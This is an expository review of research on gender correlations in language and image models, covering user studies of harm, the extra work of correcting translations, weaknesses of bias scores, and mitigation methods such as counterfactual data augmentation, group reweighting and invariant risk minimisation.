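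Wang and colleagues sorted 80 everyday objects by surveying 80 Americans, half of them women and half men. Each participant judged 20 objects, answering for American society in general rather than for themselves. Most participants linked 13 of the objects with a gender, including handbags and wine glasses with women, and ties and trucks with men. Nobody linked 18 others, including carrots and traffic lights, with either gender. Some participants, but not most, saw a stereotype in the remaining 49.

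The share of objects judged stereotypical depends heavily on which objects are listed. When another 120 people judged a set of 600 objects that included lipstick, dolls and rifles, a majority called 249 of the objects (42 per cent) stereotypical, compared with 16 per cent of the first set. Neither figure is an estimate of how many of a language model's gender correlations are stereotypes.

Participants' most common reason for calling a link a stereotype (45 per cent) was that women or men really do use the object more. The next most common (22 per cent) was that the object is linked to a job or role, such as staying at home to cook. The most common reason for calling a stereotype harmful (40 per cent) was that it excludes people from something. One participant said that linking dining tables with women meant people would look down on a man who cooks dinner. Another 26 per cent of the reasons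 were that a stereotype dictates what people must do. Neither reason for harm applies to bowls, because nobody expects women or men to have anything particular to do with them.

### No change in beliefs after one page of results

Wang and colleagues then tested whether seeing such errors changes what people think or do. They asked 600 participants to imagine that a page of search results came from their own phone. In one half of the experiment the search word was "oven", and the page had eight pictures, five with an oven and three without. There were three versions:

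- The three wrong pictures showed women, which reinforces a stereotype.
- The three wrong pictures showed men, which violates it.
- The pictures were the same as in the version with women, but the search word was "bowl".

All five correct pictures contained both an oven and a bowl, so the first and last versions differed only in the search word. The wrong pictures were real errors by a trained model. The other half of the experiment used hair dryers, with toothbrushes as the neutral object.

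Wang and colleagues measured beliefs, such as who uses ovens more, who tends to be the homemaker, and how warm and competent women are. They measured attitudes by asking about feelings towards women, including respect and pity, and about benevolent sexism, which treats women as needing protection. To measure behaviour, they had participants tag and caption pictures, because online workers like these often label the data developers use for training. They found no significant effect on any of these measures after adjusting for the number of comparisons.

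This was a weak test of lasting effects, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Participants saw one page in a study that took about ten minutes. The page labelled every wrong picture "Not in image", so participants knew the program had made a mistake. Someone who reads a translation without knowing the source language gets no such warning. The researchers say their result doesn't show that the errors are harmless, since effects on beliefs may build up over years.

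### Who minds which errors

People did report minding the errors. In a further study, 100 participants rated, on a scale from 0 to 9, how personally harmful they found different errors. Errors that reinforced a stereotype scored 0.62 points higher than neutral ones. The difference was 1.06 points among women and only 0.18 among men, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

The largest of these rating studies had 300 participants and used 40 stereotypical objects and 20 neutral ones. Participants rated whether an error made them feel upset, irritated, ashamed or distressed. Women rated stereotype-reinforcing errors 0.67 points above neutral ones, and men rated them 0.33 points above.

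Women and men disagreed about errors that violate a stereotype, such as a program finding a skirt on a man. To find out why, Wang and colleagues separated the 13 objects that people wear, such as lipstick and ties, from the other 27. The table shows the average rating for reinforcing errors minus the average for violating ones, so a negative number means people minded the violating errors more. Each figure for worn objects is the sum of two effects that Wang and colleagues report separately.

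| Objects | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 | +0.25 | −0.34 |
| 27 not worn | +0.49 | −0.03 |
| 13 worn | −0.20 | −0.97 |

The men's stronger reaction to violating errors came almost entirely from things people wear. Women also minded lipstick on a man slightly more than lipstick on a woman. Wang and colleagues had not planned this comparison, but the gap for men is larger than any other in the study.

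They suggest that some men felt their masculinity was threatened, or that some participants disliked seeing people whose clothes don't match their apparent gender. They argue that designers should give less weight to either reaction. Someone has to judge the reason for each rating, because a 6 that comes from prejudice looks the same as a 6 that comes from being demeaned.

These results give limited information about errors that match no stereotype. Wang and colleagues used these neutral errors as the baseline, so the differences show that a stereotype makes an error worse. They don't show that neutral errors are acceptable to people. All the participants were Americans who identified as women or men.

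### New beliefs about unfamiliar jobs

People already have firm ideas about women and ovens, which may be one reason a page of search results didn't change them. *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms* (Vlasceanu and Amodio, 2022) instead used four occupations that few Americans know: chandler (candle maker), draper (cloth seller), peruker (wig maker) and lapidary (gem cutter). Most people have no picture of who does these jobs, so a link between gender and one of them matches no stereotype.

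The researchers took their gender ratios from real Google image searches for "person", which they ran in the local language as if from 37 countries and repeated three months later for 52 countries. Men made up a larger share of the results in countries with more gender inequality. Their share was about 90 per cent in Hungary and Turkey, 50 per cent in Iceland and Finland, and 30 per cent in Belgium.

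In the first experiment, 130 Americans said whether a man or a woman was more likely to do each job. They then saw a mock page of image results for the job, showing either 90 per cent men or equal numbers of men and women, and answered again. Before seeing the page, they leaned towards men. Afterwards, they chose a woman 31 per cent of the time if they had seen mostly men and 58 per cent if they had seen equal numbers. The mostly male pages changed people's answers little, so the experiment shows that balanced results can weaken a male default, but it doesn't show that skewed results create one.

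A second experiment, with 137 people, compared pages of 90 per cent men with pages of 70 per cent women. This time people's answers shifted towards men after the mostly male pages and towards women after the mostly female ones.

The pages also affected a mock hiring decision. Participants in the first experiment chose between photographs of a man and a woman for each job. They were about 25 percentage points more likely to choose the woman after a balanced page than after a page of mostly men. Vlasceanu and Amodio attribute about two thirds of this effect to the change in belief. That estimate is less certain than the effect, because the same people answered both questions within minutes and may have wanted their answers to be consistent.

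A skewed source can mislead even a careful reader, because it is reasonable to infer from a page full of male wig makers that most wig makers are men. The experiments therefore weaken the idea that a correlation is harmless if it matches no stereotype, since people who see it often enough may come to believe it. For that to happen, the correlation must concern a group that people can form a belief about, such as wig makers, and it must lean the same way each time. Readers have much less to learn from a link between 1953 and "he". Many stories about the past with mostly male characters might lead readers to think that women did little in those years, but these experiments didn't test that.

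### From pictures to text

All of these experiments used pictures, and language models make a different kind of error. In image search, the program gets an object wrong while the person's gender is visible, whereas a translation system usually gets the occupation right but gets the gender wrong or supplies one that the source left open. The person described may also be the reader. People's reactions to a program that wrongly labels an object in a stranger's photo are therefore weak evidence of how a woman would feel on reading "he" about herself.

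Two findings seem likely to carry over to language models. People disagree about which correlations are stereotypes, and the harm of an error depends on who is affected. Wang and colleagues themselves apply the point to text, noting that eight methods for removing gender from word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words in a program, would treat "table" and "apple" the same as "homemaker" and "doll".

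The effect on beliefs is probably weaker for text than for images. Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) compared the two in *Online images amplify gender bias*. They had 423 Americans use Google to look up occupations, 22 each from a list of 54. One group searched for pictures and another for descriptions in news articles, while a control group looked up unrelated things such as apples and guitars. After each search, participants rated the gender they associated with an occupation from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

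The researchers then measured the strength of these associations, regardless of direction. They were 0.06 stronger in the picture group than in the text or control groups, which differed from each other by only 0.001. For the occupation "model", the average rating was −0.32 after reading text and −0.62 after looking at pictures. A separate test of unconscious associations suggested that the effect of pictures could last at least three days, though Guilbeault and colleagues treat that evidence as tentative.

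One reason for the difference is that text can leave gender out. "The doctor administered the test" doesn't mention the doctor's gender, but a photograph of a doctor nearly always suggests one. Even when the text gave a gender, the associations were somewhat weaker than with pictures (0.35 compared with 0.41).

The result for text offers only limited reassurance about language models. Participants read news articles, many of which described an occupation without any gendered word, and that neutrality may have protected them. A model that adds "he" when it translates or rewrites such an article removes that neutrality. The text may also have had a real effect, because the statistics rule out only a difference of 0.11 or more between the text and control groups, which is nearly twice the effect of the pictures.

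### The work of correcting a translation

Some harms, such as the extra work of correcting a translation, don't depend on what anyone believes. A woman who uses a translation system for her CV has to change every masculine form that refers to her. Savoldi and colleagues measured how much work this takes by having 74 professional translators and 14 Italian high-school students correct Google Translate's output from English into Italian, Spanish or German.

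Each set contained 250 sentences from Wikipedia biographies or TED talks, and every sentence referred to a person whose gender the translation had to show. One participant corrected the machine translation to make the person a woman, and another corrected the same translation to make the person a man. Each participant worked on equal numbers of feminine and masculine versions and never saw the same sentence twice, so harder sentences or slower participants can't explain a difference between the feminine and masculine totals.

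In the table, each cell gives the feminine figure and then the masculine one. The times are totals for the whole set.

| Sentences | Time | Edits per 100 words | Sentences changed, of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, biographies with a gender cue | 2 h 58 min / 2 h 11 min | 8.2 / 5.2 | 142 / 83 |
| Italian, speakers saying "I", no cue | 2 h 33 min / 1 h 27 min | 8.1 / 3.2 | 226 / 58 |
| Italian, biographies without a cue | 2 h 38 min / 57 min | 16.5 / 5.5 | 243 / 70 |
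| Spanish, biographies without a cue | 2 h 13 min / 1 h 13 min | 14.9 / 5.8 | 242 / 93 |
| German, biographies without a cue | 2 h 12 min / 30 min | 15.6 / 2.5 | 228 / 40 |
| Italian, biographies without a cue, students | 2 h 8 min / 29 min | 13.2 / 1.8 | 242 / 38 |

On average, the feminine versions took 2.2 times as long as the masculine ones and needed 3.2 times as many edits. (Savoldi and colleagues report four times as many edits in their summary, but their averages give 3.2.) The extra time was about 19 seconds per sentence. The gap was smallest when the English contained a cue such as "she", but even then the feminine versions took 47 minutes longer.

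The professionals also improved the general wording of both versions, which makes the relative gap look smaller. The students changed almost nothing except gendered words, so their figures are the closest estimate of the extra work caused by the gender errors alone. They spent more than four times as long on the feminine versions as on the masculine ones.

The sentences from talks are most useful for studying errors that match no stereotype. The biographies mostly test words for occupations, which carry gender stereotypes. In the talks, the speaker says "I", and almost any kind of word can show the speaker's gender, including an adjective or a verb form. Participants still had to change 226 of the 250 sentences to make the speaker a woman and only 58 to make the speaker a man, so a masculine default is enough to cause the extra work, even without a stereotype.

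Savoldi and colleagues also estimated the cost in money for the three Italian sets that professionals corrected. They assumed a full rate of €0.09 per word for translation. Under one common scheme, a client pays 35 per cent of that rate if the text needs fewer than 10 edits per 100 words, and 40 per cent if it needs 10 to 20. The feminine versions averaged 10.9 edits and the masculine ones 4.6. For a text of 5,629 words, the prices are

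- feminine: 5,629 × €0.09 × 0.40 = about €203
- masculine: 5,629 × €0.09 × 0.35 = about €177

When the price is banded by the number of edits per 100 words, the client who needs feminine forms pays 14 per cent more. Under a flat rate per word, both clients pay €177, but the translator spends about 78 per cent longer on the feminine version for the same fee. The 14 per cent is an illustration, not a measurement of what anyone paid, and it depends on where the price bands fall. With one fewer edit per 100 words, the feminine version would have cost the same as the masculine one.

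The measurements of time and edits are solid, but they cover only one system and texts in which every sentence needs a gendered form. The gap would be much smaller in a manual that hardly mentions people. However, the study may understate the harm in other situations, because its participants knew which gender each person should have and were looking for mistakes. A user who reads the target language poorly might miss the error and send off a CV that describes her as a man.

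### Scores that miss the harm

Developers usually check for gender bias with automatic scores, so it matters whether those scores reflect how the bias affects people. Savoldi and colleagues tested a score based on BLEU, which rates a machine translation by how many word sequences it shares with a reference translation. The bias score is the BLEU result against a feminine reference minus the result against a masculine one. Its correlation with the gap in edits between feminine and masculine translations was −0.19, and its correlation with the gap in editing time was −0.18. Negative correlations are expected, because better translations have higher BLEU scores and need fewer edits, but at −0.19 the score accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variation in the edit gap.

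This comparison was made sentence by sentence, where BLEU is least reliable. The score may still correctly show that a system favours masculine forms overall, but not which sentences cause people the most work or how large the burden is.

Wang and colleagues found a different mismatch in scores for "bias amplification", which count any strengthening of a correlation in the training data as a fault. One such score classes ovens, wine glasses and potted plants as associated with men because they are in the image collection, but participants associated all three with women. A developer who used this score to correct the program could produce more of the errors that women mind most.

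The same score was also poor at identifying stereotypes in the larger set of objects. Its 249 most "biased" objects included 124 (50 per cent) of the 249 that people had called stereotypical, compared with about 42 per cent expected by chance. It did better on the smaller set, with 7 of 13 correct, compared with about 2 expected by chance.

Stereotype benchmarks have the opposite weakness, since they test only for problems that someone already expects. Dev and colleagues sorted 43 measures of bias by the harm each one captures. They classed the pronoun tests built on occupations, including Winogender and WinoBias, as measures of stereotyping and erasure. None of these tests measures whether a system works less well for one group, which is the harm in the translation study. They also cannot detect a gender preference in a sentence that mentions no occupation, such as "We appreciate that ___'s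 here".

A good benchmark score may also mean less than it once did. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), in a study published by the AI-testing company Giskard, report that recent models score so well on the well-known bias tests that the tests no longer distinguish between them. Yet when 247 people rated associations that the models had produced, they found harmful ones from every model. These harmful associations were themselves stereotypes, so the study shows that the tests can miss harm, but it doesn't show that neutral correlations cause harm.

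### Being called the wrong gender

Calling a woman "he" misgenders her, whatever her job or possessions. Kotek and colleagues write that misgendering marginalises people and undermines their sense of self. Their tests measured how often models misgender people, but they asserted these effects without testing them.

Some of the errors involve people whom most tests leave out. About 2 per cent of the rewrites wrongly assigned a gender to someone other than the main person, or mishandled neutral wording in some other way. One text said that Eli Thompson had cooked dinner for "the husband", and GPT-4o changed this to "her husband", which made Eli a woman. Another writer described being caught hunting in a national park without mentioning their own gender, and the rewrite was about a hunter who "found himself" in a confrontation. The same could happen to anyone who uses a chatbot to polish a message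 about their own life.

Other rewrites removed the individual. When a text used "they" for a new neighbour, Mr Jackson, the rewrite described "the Jacksons" instead. Using "they" for everyone doesn't fully solve the problem either. Kotek and colleagues point out that a neutral pronoun can misgender someone who has said they use "she" or "he", a slight familiar to some transgender people.

In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, Gaba (2025) interviewed 25 people, including non-binary and transgender participants, about ChatGPT's answers to prompts with and without gendered wording. When a prompt mentioned gender, ChatGPT tailored its answer to that identity, and non-binary participants were particularly likely to encounter condescending or stereotyped portrayals. The interviews concern tone more than pronouns, and 25 people are too few to show how common the experience is. The evidence on harm is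 thinnest for non-binary people, whom models often misgender, because Wang and colleagues recruited only women and men, less than 1 per cent of Vlasceanu and Amodio's participants were non-binary, and the translation study covered only feminine and masculine forms.

### Decisions that nobody can anticipate

A woman who applies for an engineering job may know the stereotype she faces, and an auditor can test for it. Few people would think to check whether a year or a place name in an application affects how a model treats the applicant. People usually need to know what influenced a decision to contest it, but Karvonen and Marks found that models' written reasons can omit gender even when the decision changed with the candidate's identity. Two versions of one Pythia model also leaned in opposite directions on the same neutral sentences, so a lean that an auditor finds in one version could be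 reversed in the next.

Belem and colleagues make a related argument for testing neutral sentences. They argue that people use language models for so many purposes that tests limited to known stereotypes will miss bias in unexpected places.

This harm has been argued for but not measured, since the studies of dates and neutral sentences recorded the probabilities of pronouns rather than decisions about people. A reasonable reply is that if an arbitrary influence sometimes helps women and sometimes men, the person who loses out has been treated carelessly, but no more so than if the model had misread a telephone number. The complaint is then about the quality of the decision rather than about gender.

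### Accuracy fault or harm in itself

| Harm | Does it need a stereotype? | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Distress at seeing an error | No, but a stereotype usually makes it worse for women | Measured for image search |
| Extra work | No, a masculine default is enough | Measured for translation |
| Extra cost | No | Calculated from the measured edits |
| New beliefs about a group | No, but the errors must lean one way | Measured for pictures, argued for text |
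| Being misgendered | No | Frequency measured, effect on people argued |
| Decisions nobody can anticipate or contest | No | Argued |

One argument for treating neutral errors as ordinary inaccuracies is that they don't convey a stereotype. Wrongly reporting bowls beside women implies nothing about what women are like or should do, and people mind it less than the same mistake with ovens. Treating every difference between women and men as a harm spreads effort over items such as "table" and "apple", and the bias-amplification scores show that it can make stereotyped errors more frequent. Neutral errors also convey no overall message if some favor men and others favor women. Most of the models that Belem and colleagues tested preferred "he" in one harmless sentence and "she" in another. Developers could then rank these errors like any others, by how often they happen and how serious their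 effects are.

Belem and colleagues argue that if a model writes "We appreciate that he's here" much more often than the same sentence with "she", the difference could suggest that men's company is worth more than women's, though one sentence is limited support for such a broad conclusion.

The argument is much stronger when a preference runs the same way across many sentences. Dev and colleagues observe that some harms become visible only in the overall distribution. One "he" for a person of unknown gender does little, but if nine in ten such people are called "he", the text largely leaves women out. They also hold that a system should represent women surgeons even where there are few of them, so matching the real proportions would not be a full defence. The translation study also measured a burden on people who need feminine forms, which they bear regardless of what anyone believes about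 them.

The harm therefore seems to depend more on whether the errors fall repeatedly on the same people than on whether they match a stereotype. Neutral errors scattered in both directions are mainly an accuracy problem. A masculine default does harm even without a stereotype, and the best evidence is the time people spent correcting it. The link between dates and pronouns is an intermediate case, because in a model that already favours "he", the errors it adds in texts about earlier years fall mostly on women. How much this harms them depends on how often real texts leave gender as open as McMilin's test sentences do.

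## Changing the training data or the training method

A language model learns a spurious gender correlation because doing so lowers its training loss. Developers can try to prevent this by changing the training text or the loss function.

### Swapping the gendered words

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) adds copies of training sentences with the gendered words swapped. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) gives the example "She is a mother of two kids and works as a software engineer". The basic procedure has three steps:

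1. Look up each word in a list of gendered pairs, which here picks out "she" and "mother".
2. Replace each of these with its partner, giving "He is a father of two kids and works as a software engineer".
3. Add the new sentence to the training data and keep the original.

In the earlier invented example, "he" followed "the engineer said that" 70 out of 100 times, "she" 20 times and "they" 10 times. Adding a copy of every sentence with "he" and "she" swapped gives 90 cases of "he", 90 of "she" and 20 of "they". The penalty is then lowest when the model gives "he" and "she" a probability of 45 per cent each.

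CDA needs a list of gendered words, but not a list of the neutral words linked to them. Swapping leaves "engineer", "1953" and every other neutral word in place, so each ends up equally often with "he" and "she". In the invented encyclopedia, the 50 men and 10 women from 1900 would become 60 of each, and the 60 men and 40 women from 2000 would become 100 of each, so the date would no longer help predict the pronoun. An equal split is correct here only because women were about half the population.

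### Names, grammar and facts

Simple swapping produces mismatches when a text names someone. For example, "Maria is a mother" would become "Maria is a father". One early remedy was to leave a gendered word unchanged if it referred to a named person. Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) point out in *It's All in the Name* that this can make matters worse. If a text calls Tom a powerful executive and refers to him as "he", the copy is identical to the original, so the training data contain the link between "he" and "executive" twice.

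Hall Maudslay and colleagues swapped names too. They took the 2,500 most common names of each gender from US Social Security records and paired names that were similarly common and similarly specific to one gender. Matching by frequency alone could pair "John" with "Taylor", which both women and men use, while matching by gender specificity alone could pair the common "James" with the rare "Sybil". They also made the swaps in a random half of the documents instead of duplicating the text, because duplication gives almost every word an even count, which never happens in natural writing.

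The method was tested on word vectors trained on news and on Wikipedia. One test, for example, measured how much closer words for mathematics were to male words than words for art were. Each result was expressed as a standardised difference called d. Across six tests, the average d was 1.60 with no treatment, 1.39 for the best versions that left names alone and 0.95 with names swapped. Swapping names therefore reduced the gender association a lot, but much of it remained.

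Grammar causes further errors. Even in English, "her" can become "his" or "him", so "her teacher was proud of her" should become "his teacher was proud of him". In Spanish, changing the engineer in "el ingeniero experto" (the skilled engineer) to a woman also changes the article and the adjective, giving "la ingeniera experta". Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues built a program that analyses the sentence, changes the gender of one noun, identifies the other words that must change and generates their new forms (*Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, 2019).

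The program produced the right form for 90 per cent of words in Spanish and 87 per cent in Hebrew, but most words don't need to change, and simple hand-written rules scored 86 and 84 per cent. The program found only 74 per cent of the necessary gender changes in Spanish and 62 per cent in Hebrew. In "él es un ingeniero y escritor" (he is an engineer and writer), it could change the word for engineer to the feminine but leave the word for writer masculine. Despite these errors, training on the augmented text reduced stereotyping by an average factor of 2.5 across four languages.

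Some swaps are grammatical but false. *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024) gives the example of a sentence about hot flashes caused by menopause, which makes little sense for most men. *Counter-GAP* (2023), a bias test built from swapped passages, rejects any swap that changes the gender of a historical person. This rule is a particular problem for the link between early dates and "he", because the biographies that may teach a model this link describe real people. A developer has to either leave them unswapped and keep the link, or swap them and train the model on false statements about history.

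Swapped text can also make a model worse at language in general. Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, measured how often BERT scored a meaningful continuation of a sentence above a meaningless one. Training on swapped sentences cut this rate from 79.9 to 68.4 per cent. They then had a larger model, Llama 3 8B, rewrite each swapped sentence with more context, and discarded the 30 per cent of rewrites on which BERT's predictions were most uncertain. Training on the rest brought the rate back up to 78.7 per cent.

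The better sentences in the richer version of CDA repaired most of the damage to BERT's language ability but left most of the measured stereotyping in place. BERT rated the stereotypical continuation as more likely in 60.0 per cent of StereoSet's gender items before treatment, 58.6 per cent after ordinary CDA and 57.8 per cent after the richer version, where 50 per cent would mean no preference.

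### The 2020 experiments on BERT and ALBERT

Webster and colleagues tested CDA in 2020 on BERT and on ALBERT, a similar model with far fewer parameters. They used their two-gap sentences, such as the one about studying at college, along with three other measures:

- **Pronouns.** The correlation between women's share of an occupation and how readily the model links "she" to it in Winogender sentences.
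- **Similarity.** The model rates how similar "A nurse is walking" is to "A man is walking" and to "A woman is walking". The measure is the correlation between the difference in these ratings and women's share of the occupation.
- **Biographies.** How steeply the gender gap in true positive rates on *Bias in Bios* changes with women's share of an occupation.

Models with the same accuracy could differ widely on these measures. Two sizes of ALBERT both scored 0.92 for accuracy on the pronoun task, but their correlations with women's share of occupations were 0.28 and 0.50. No model was best on everything, and larger BERT models were not consistently better or worse than smaller ones.

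Webster and colleagues also tried dropout, a method that doesn't use information about gender. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and developers normally use it to stop a model from memorising its training data. Webster and colleagues suspected that it would also weaken associations between words. The table shows the results for the largest BERT model. For the first five rows, lower is better.

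| Measure | Original | More dropout | CDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns (correlation) | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Similarity (correlation) | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| Biographies (slope) | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Gender-linked words per template, with nouns such as "the poetess" | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Gender-linked words per template, with first names | 3.4 | 0.7 | 3.1 |
| Accuracy on pronouns | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
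| Accuracy on similarity | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

CDA nearly eliminated the similarity correlation but hardly affected the words linked to first names, probably because its list of words to swap contained no names. Increasing dropout greatly reduced the links to names but also lowered accuracy. The dropout figures are the best from several settings, so they make the method look somewhat better than it is. Neither method improved the result for biographies, the only one of the four measures based on web text. Webster and colleagues blame this partly on errors in the dataset's labels.

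Webster and colleagues then tested whether CDA affects words that were not swapped. They replaced names beginning with A to M with names of a randomly chosen gender, and tested names beginning with N to Z. The number of gender-linked words per template fell from 3.9 to 1.2 for the treated names and from 2.5 to 2.0 for the untreated ones. They see this as a sign that CDA weakens a general concept of gender in the model, but the effect on untreated names was small. Replacing names with others of the *same* gender also reduced the number for treated names, from 3.9 to 2.5, so about half of the reduction for those names did not come from balancing gender.

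The effects of CDA and dropout partly lasted through further training. When Webster and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to judge sentence similarity, it learned the gender correlation along with the task, but models already treated with CDA or dropout learned less of it. When they froze most of the layers, the CDA model stayed as accurate as the original, while the dropout model lost accuracy. They concluded that developers could treat a model once and reuse it for many tasks, although they tracked how models relearned the correlation on only one task.

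### Balancing groups and reducing the worst error

A developer can also keep the text unchanged and give some examples more weight. Suppose a classifier must tell surgeons from nurses using these invented training data:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeons | 450 | 50 |
| Nurses | 50 | 450 |

Suppose that a rule that calls every man a surgeon and every woman a nurse is wrong for 10 per cent of people in the training data, while a rule based on descriptions of their work is wrong for 15 per cent of each group (male surgeons, female surgeons, male nurses and female nurses). Ordinary training favours the gender rule because its average error is lower. Group-balanced training gives the four groups equal weight, which raises the gender rule's error to 50 per cent. Worst-group training minimises the highest error rate in any group, which is 100 per cent for the gender rule and 15 per cent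 for the other. Both methods therefore favour the rule based on work.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) notes that Group DRO, a worst-group method, requires a group label for every example. Another method, JTT, avoids this by training a first model and then giving extra weight to the examples that model got wrong. In the table, these would be the 50 female surgeons and 50 male nurses. But if some training labels are wrong, JTT gives extra weight to those examples as well.

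Neither method would remove the link between date and pronoun in the invented encyclopedia if the developer considered only gender. The encyclopedia has 110 men and 50 women, so counting each woman 2.2 times would balance the totals. But the share of "she" would then be 31 per cent for 1900 and 59 per cent for 2000, so the date would still help to predict the pronoun. JTT would also fail, because its first model would predict "he" for everyone and all 50 women would get the same extra weight, whatever their year. To remove the link, the developer would have to know that the year matters and balance the genders within each year. Even this approach is unreliable for features that a model needs, such as "not" in a film review.

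Balanced totals can be misleading in real data too. Saunders and Byrne (2020), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem*, trained an English–Spanish system on United Nations documents. The documents had only 1.1 sentences with masculine words for every sentence with feminine words, largely because of phrases such as "violence against women". The system still translated people in WinoMT as masculine more than six times as often as feminine.

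### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) relies on differences between sources of data. The developer divides the training data into "environments" in which the task is the same but the unwanted link varies in strength. Training then penalises a model if rescaling its scores would make it fit any one environment better. In its usual approximate form, IRM minimises the sum over the environments e of

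R_e(Φ) + λ · [dR_e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1]²

Here Φ is the model's score for an answer, R_e is the ordinary training penalty in environment e, w is a number that multiplies the score, and λ sets the strength of the extra penalty. The derivative is zero when the scores are the right size for that environment. If a feature is more reliable in one environment than another, no single size is right for both, so the extra penalty is positive.

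Grunenwald and colleagues tested IRM on *Bias in Bios*. They used ten pairs of one mostly male and one mostly female occupation, such as physician and nurse. In one training environment, 99 per cent of people had the more common gender for their occupation, and in the other 80 per cent did. In the test set, nobody did, so all the nurses were men and all the physicians were women.

They also flipped 25 per cent of the training labels, because the biographies otherwise reveal the occupation so clearly that gender adds little. After the flips, gender agrees with the label in

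- first environment: 0.99 × 0.75 + 0.01 × 0.25 = 74.5 per cent of cases
- second environment: 0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 65 per cent of cases

A model that read the person's work perfectly would match the label in 75 per cent of cases in both environments. Gender is almost as good a clue as the work in the first environment, but less reliable in the second.

These figures show why IRM discourages the use of gender. A classifier that used only gender would fit the combined data best by giving the matching occupation a probability of about 70 per cent, which is too low for the first environment and too high for the second. Its ordinary penalty, summed over both environments, would be 0.16 lower than that of guessing. But IRM would add an extra penalty of 3.15 at the experiment's setting of λ = 1,000, so ignoring gender gives a much lower total penalty.

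The table shows accuracy on the reversed test set for three of the pairs and the average for all ten.

| Occupations | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney and paralegal | 8.4% | 47.1% |
| Physician and nurse | 35.0% | 83.6% |
| DJ and paralegal | 74.9% | 81.5% |
| Average of ten pairs | 43.35% | 78.78% |

With ordinary training, the classifier did worse than guessing on average, which shows how heavily it relied on gender. IRM raised accuracy for every pair of occupations. The average gain was larger for similar occupations (43.9 points) than for dissimilar ones (26.9 points), since similar occupations offer fewer clues besides gender. For attorneys and paralegals, the classifier did slightly worse than guessing even with IRM.

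The conditions strongly favoured IRM. Grunenwald and colleagues used gender labels to build environments that differed in exactly the unwanted gender link, and the flipped labels made gender an unusually useful clue. They trained only the last layer of a small language model. In a single run with six occupations, ordinary training reached 70.6 per cent accuracy on a test set with the link reversed, and only about a quarter of the model's predictions followed the misleading gender clue.

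In the same study's experiments with artificial clues, IRM lowered accuracy by 2.2 to 11.7 points on test data that resembled the training data, where the link still held. Grunenwald and colleagues also report that earlier studies found little benefit from IRM when the environments were natural categories, such as genres of text, instead of groups built around a known bias.

### Small balanced sets for translation

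For translation, Saunders and Byrne fine-tuned existing systems on only 388 sentences, which used each of 194 professions once with "his" and once with "her" in the pattern "The [profession] finished [his/her] work". For comparison, they also fine-tuned the systems on a much larger set of ordinary sentences and their gender-swapped copies. Each cell in the table gives accuracy on WinoMT, followed by the BLEU score for ordinary translation.

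| Training | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 60.1% / 42.7 | 49.6% / 27.8 | 51.3% / 23.8 |
| Ordinary and swapped sentences | 64.0% / 42.5 | 52.8% / 27.7 | 48.3% / 23.8 |
| 388 balanced sentences | 78.3% / 40.8 | 68.6% / 26.7 | 65.7% / 22.9 |
| 388 sentences, trained for longer | 85.3% / 36.5 | 72.4% / 25.3 | 72.6% / 22.5 |
| 388 sentences, with protected weights | 74.2% / 42.2 | 67.8% / 27.2 | 65.2% / 23.3 |

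The small set worked far better than the large one. One likely reason is that Saunders and Byrne used the original system to translate the swapped English sentences, so its masculine default could re-enter the training data. The gain did not come only from learning the feminine forms of the tested professions. Accuracy in German still reached 71.2 per cent when they removed every profession that appears in WinoMT and added sentences such as "The tall woman finished her work" in their place.

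Longer training increased accuracy but made ordinary translation worse. The last row uses elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to the weights that mattered most to the original system. Saunders and Byrne also tried keeping the original translation and using the fine-tuned system only to choose the gender of its words. In German, this gave 81.7 per cent accuracy, and the BLEU score of 42.5 was almost the same as the original system's.

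All 388 sentences contain a gender cue, so they train a system to follow cues but not to leave gender open when there are none. The same gap may help explain why TowerPlus followed pronouns well but kept a strong masculine default in the tests by Manna and colleagues.

Zahraei and Emami fine-tuned the open translation model mBART-50 on a set built from 1,810 short passages, some with a clue to the person's gender and some without. The fine-tuned model scored 87.6 per cent on their test, compared with 35.4 per cent for the 2023 version of GPT-4, and did well even in Estonian and Azerbaijani, which were not in the training set. Its general translation quality fell slightly. Part of its lead comes from the test's unusual reference answer, "one", which appeared in the fine-tuned model's training data. GPT-4 remained slightly better on sentences with a clue.

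Later training can weaken a model's control of gender. *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (Scholz, Thulke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B could follow instructions to translate sentences using the opposite gender from the source. Fine-tuning on Spanish and English translations made it worse at this. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) limited the loss on general benchmarks to 1.7 points, compared with 11.0 without it, but did not preserve the control of gender. Only mixing examples of the gender task into the training data preserved it, and the benefit did not carry over to differently worded instructions. The study measured whether the model follows a request, not which gender it chooses by default. Still, it suggests that developers can't rely on a general safeguard to preserve gender behaviour, because EWC protects only the abilities covered by its reference data.

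### Correlations that nobody has listed

Nearly all of these methods require someone to know in advance that gender is the problem. CDA usually needs a list of gendered words. *FairFlow* (2024) replaces the hand-made list with a model that writes the swapped sentences, but the developer still has to choose what to swap. Group DRO needs gender labels, and Grunenwald and colleagues used them to build their environments. The usual swapping lists, like the *Bias in Bios* labels, cover only women and men. Webster and colleagues note that changing "the man who pioneered the church" to "the person who pioneered the church" would require a list with neutral terms.

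Group balancing requires the developer to name both gender and the feature linked to it, as the encyclopedia example shows. CDA requires the developer to name only gender, which makes it the most promising of these methods for links such as the one between 1953 and "he", provided that the developer can swap the gendered words in the relevant texts without making the texts false.

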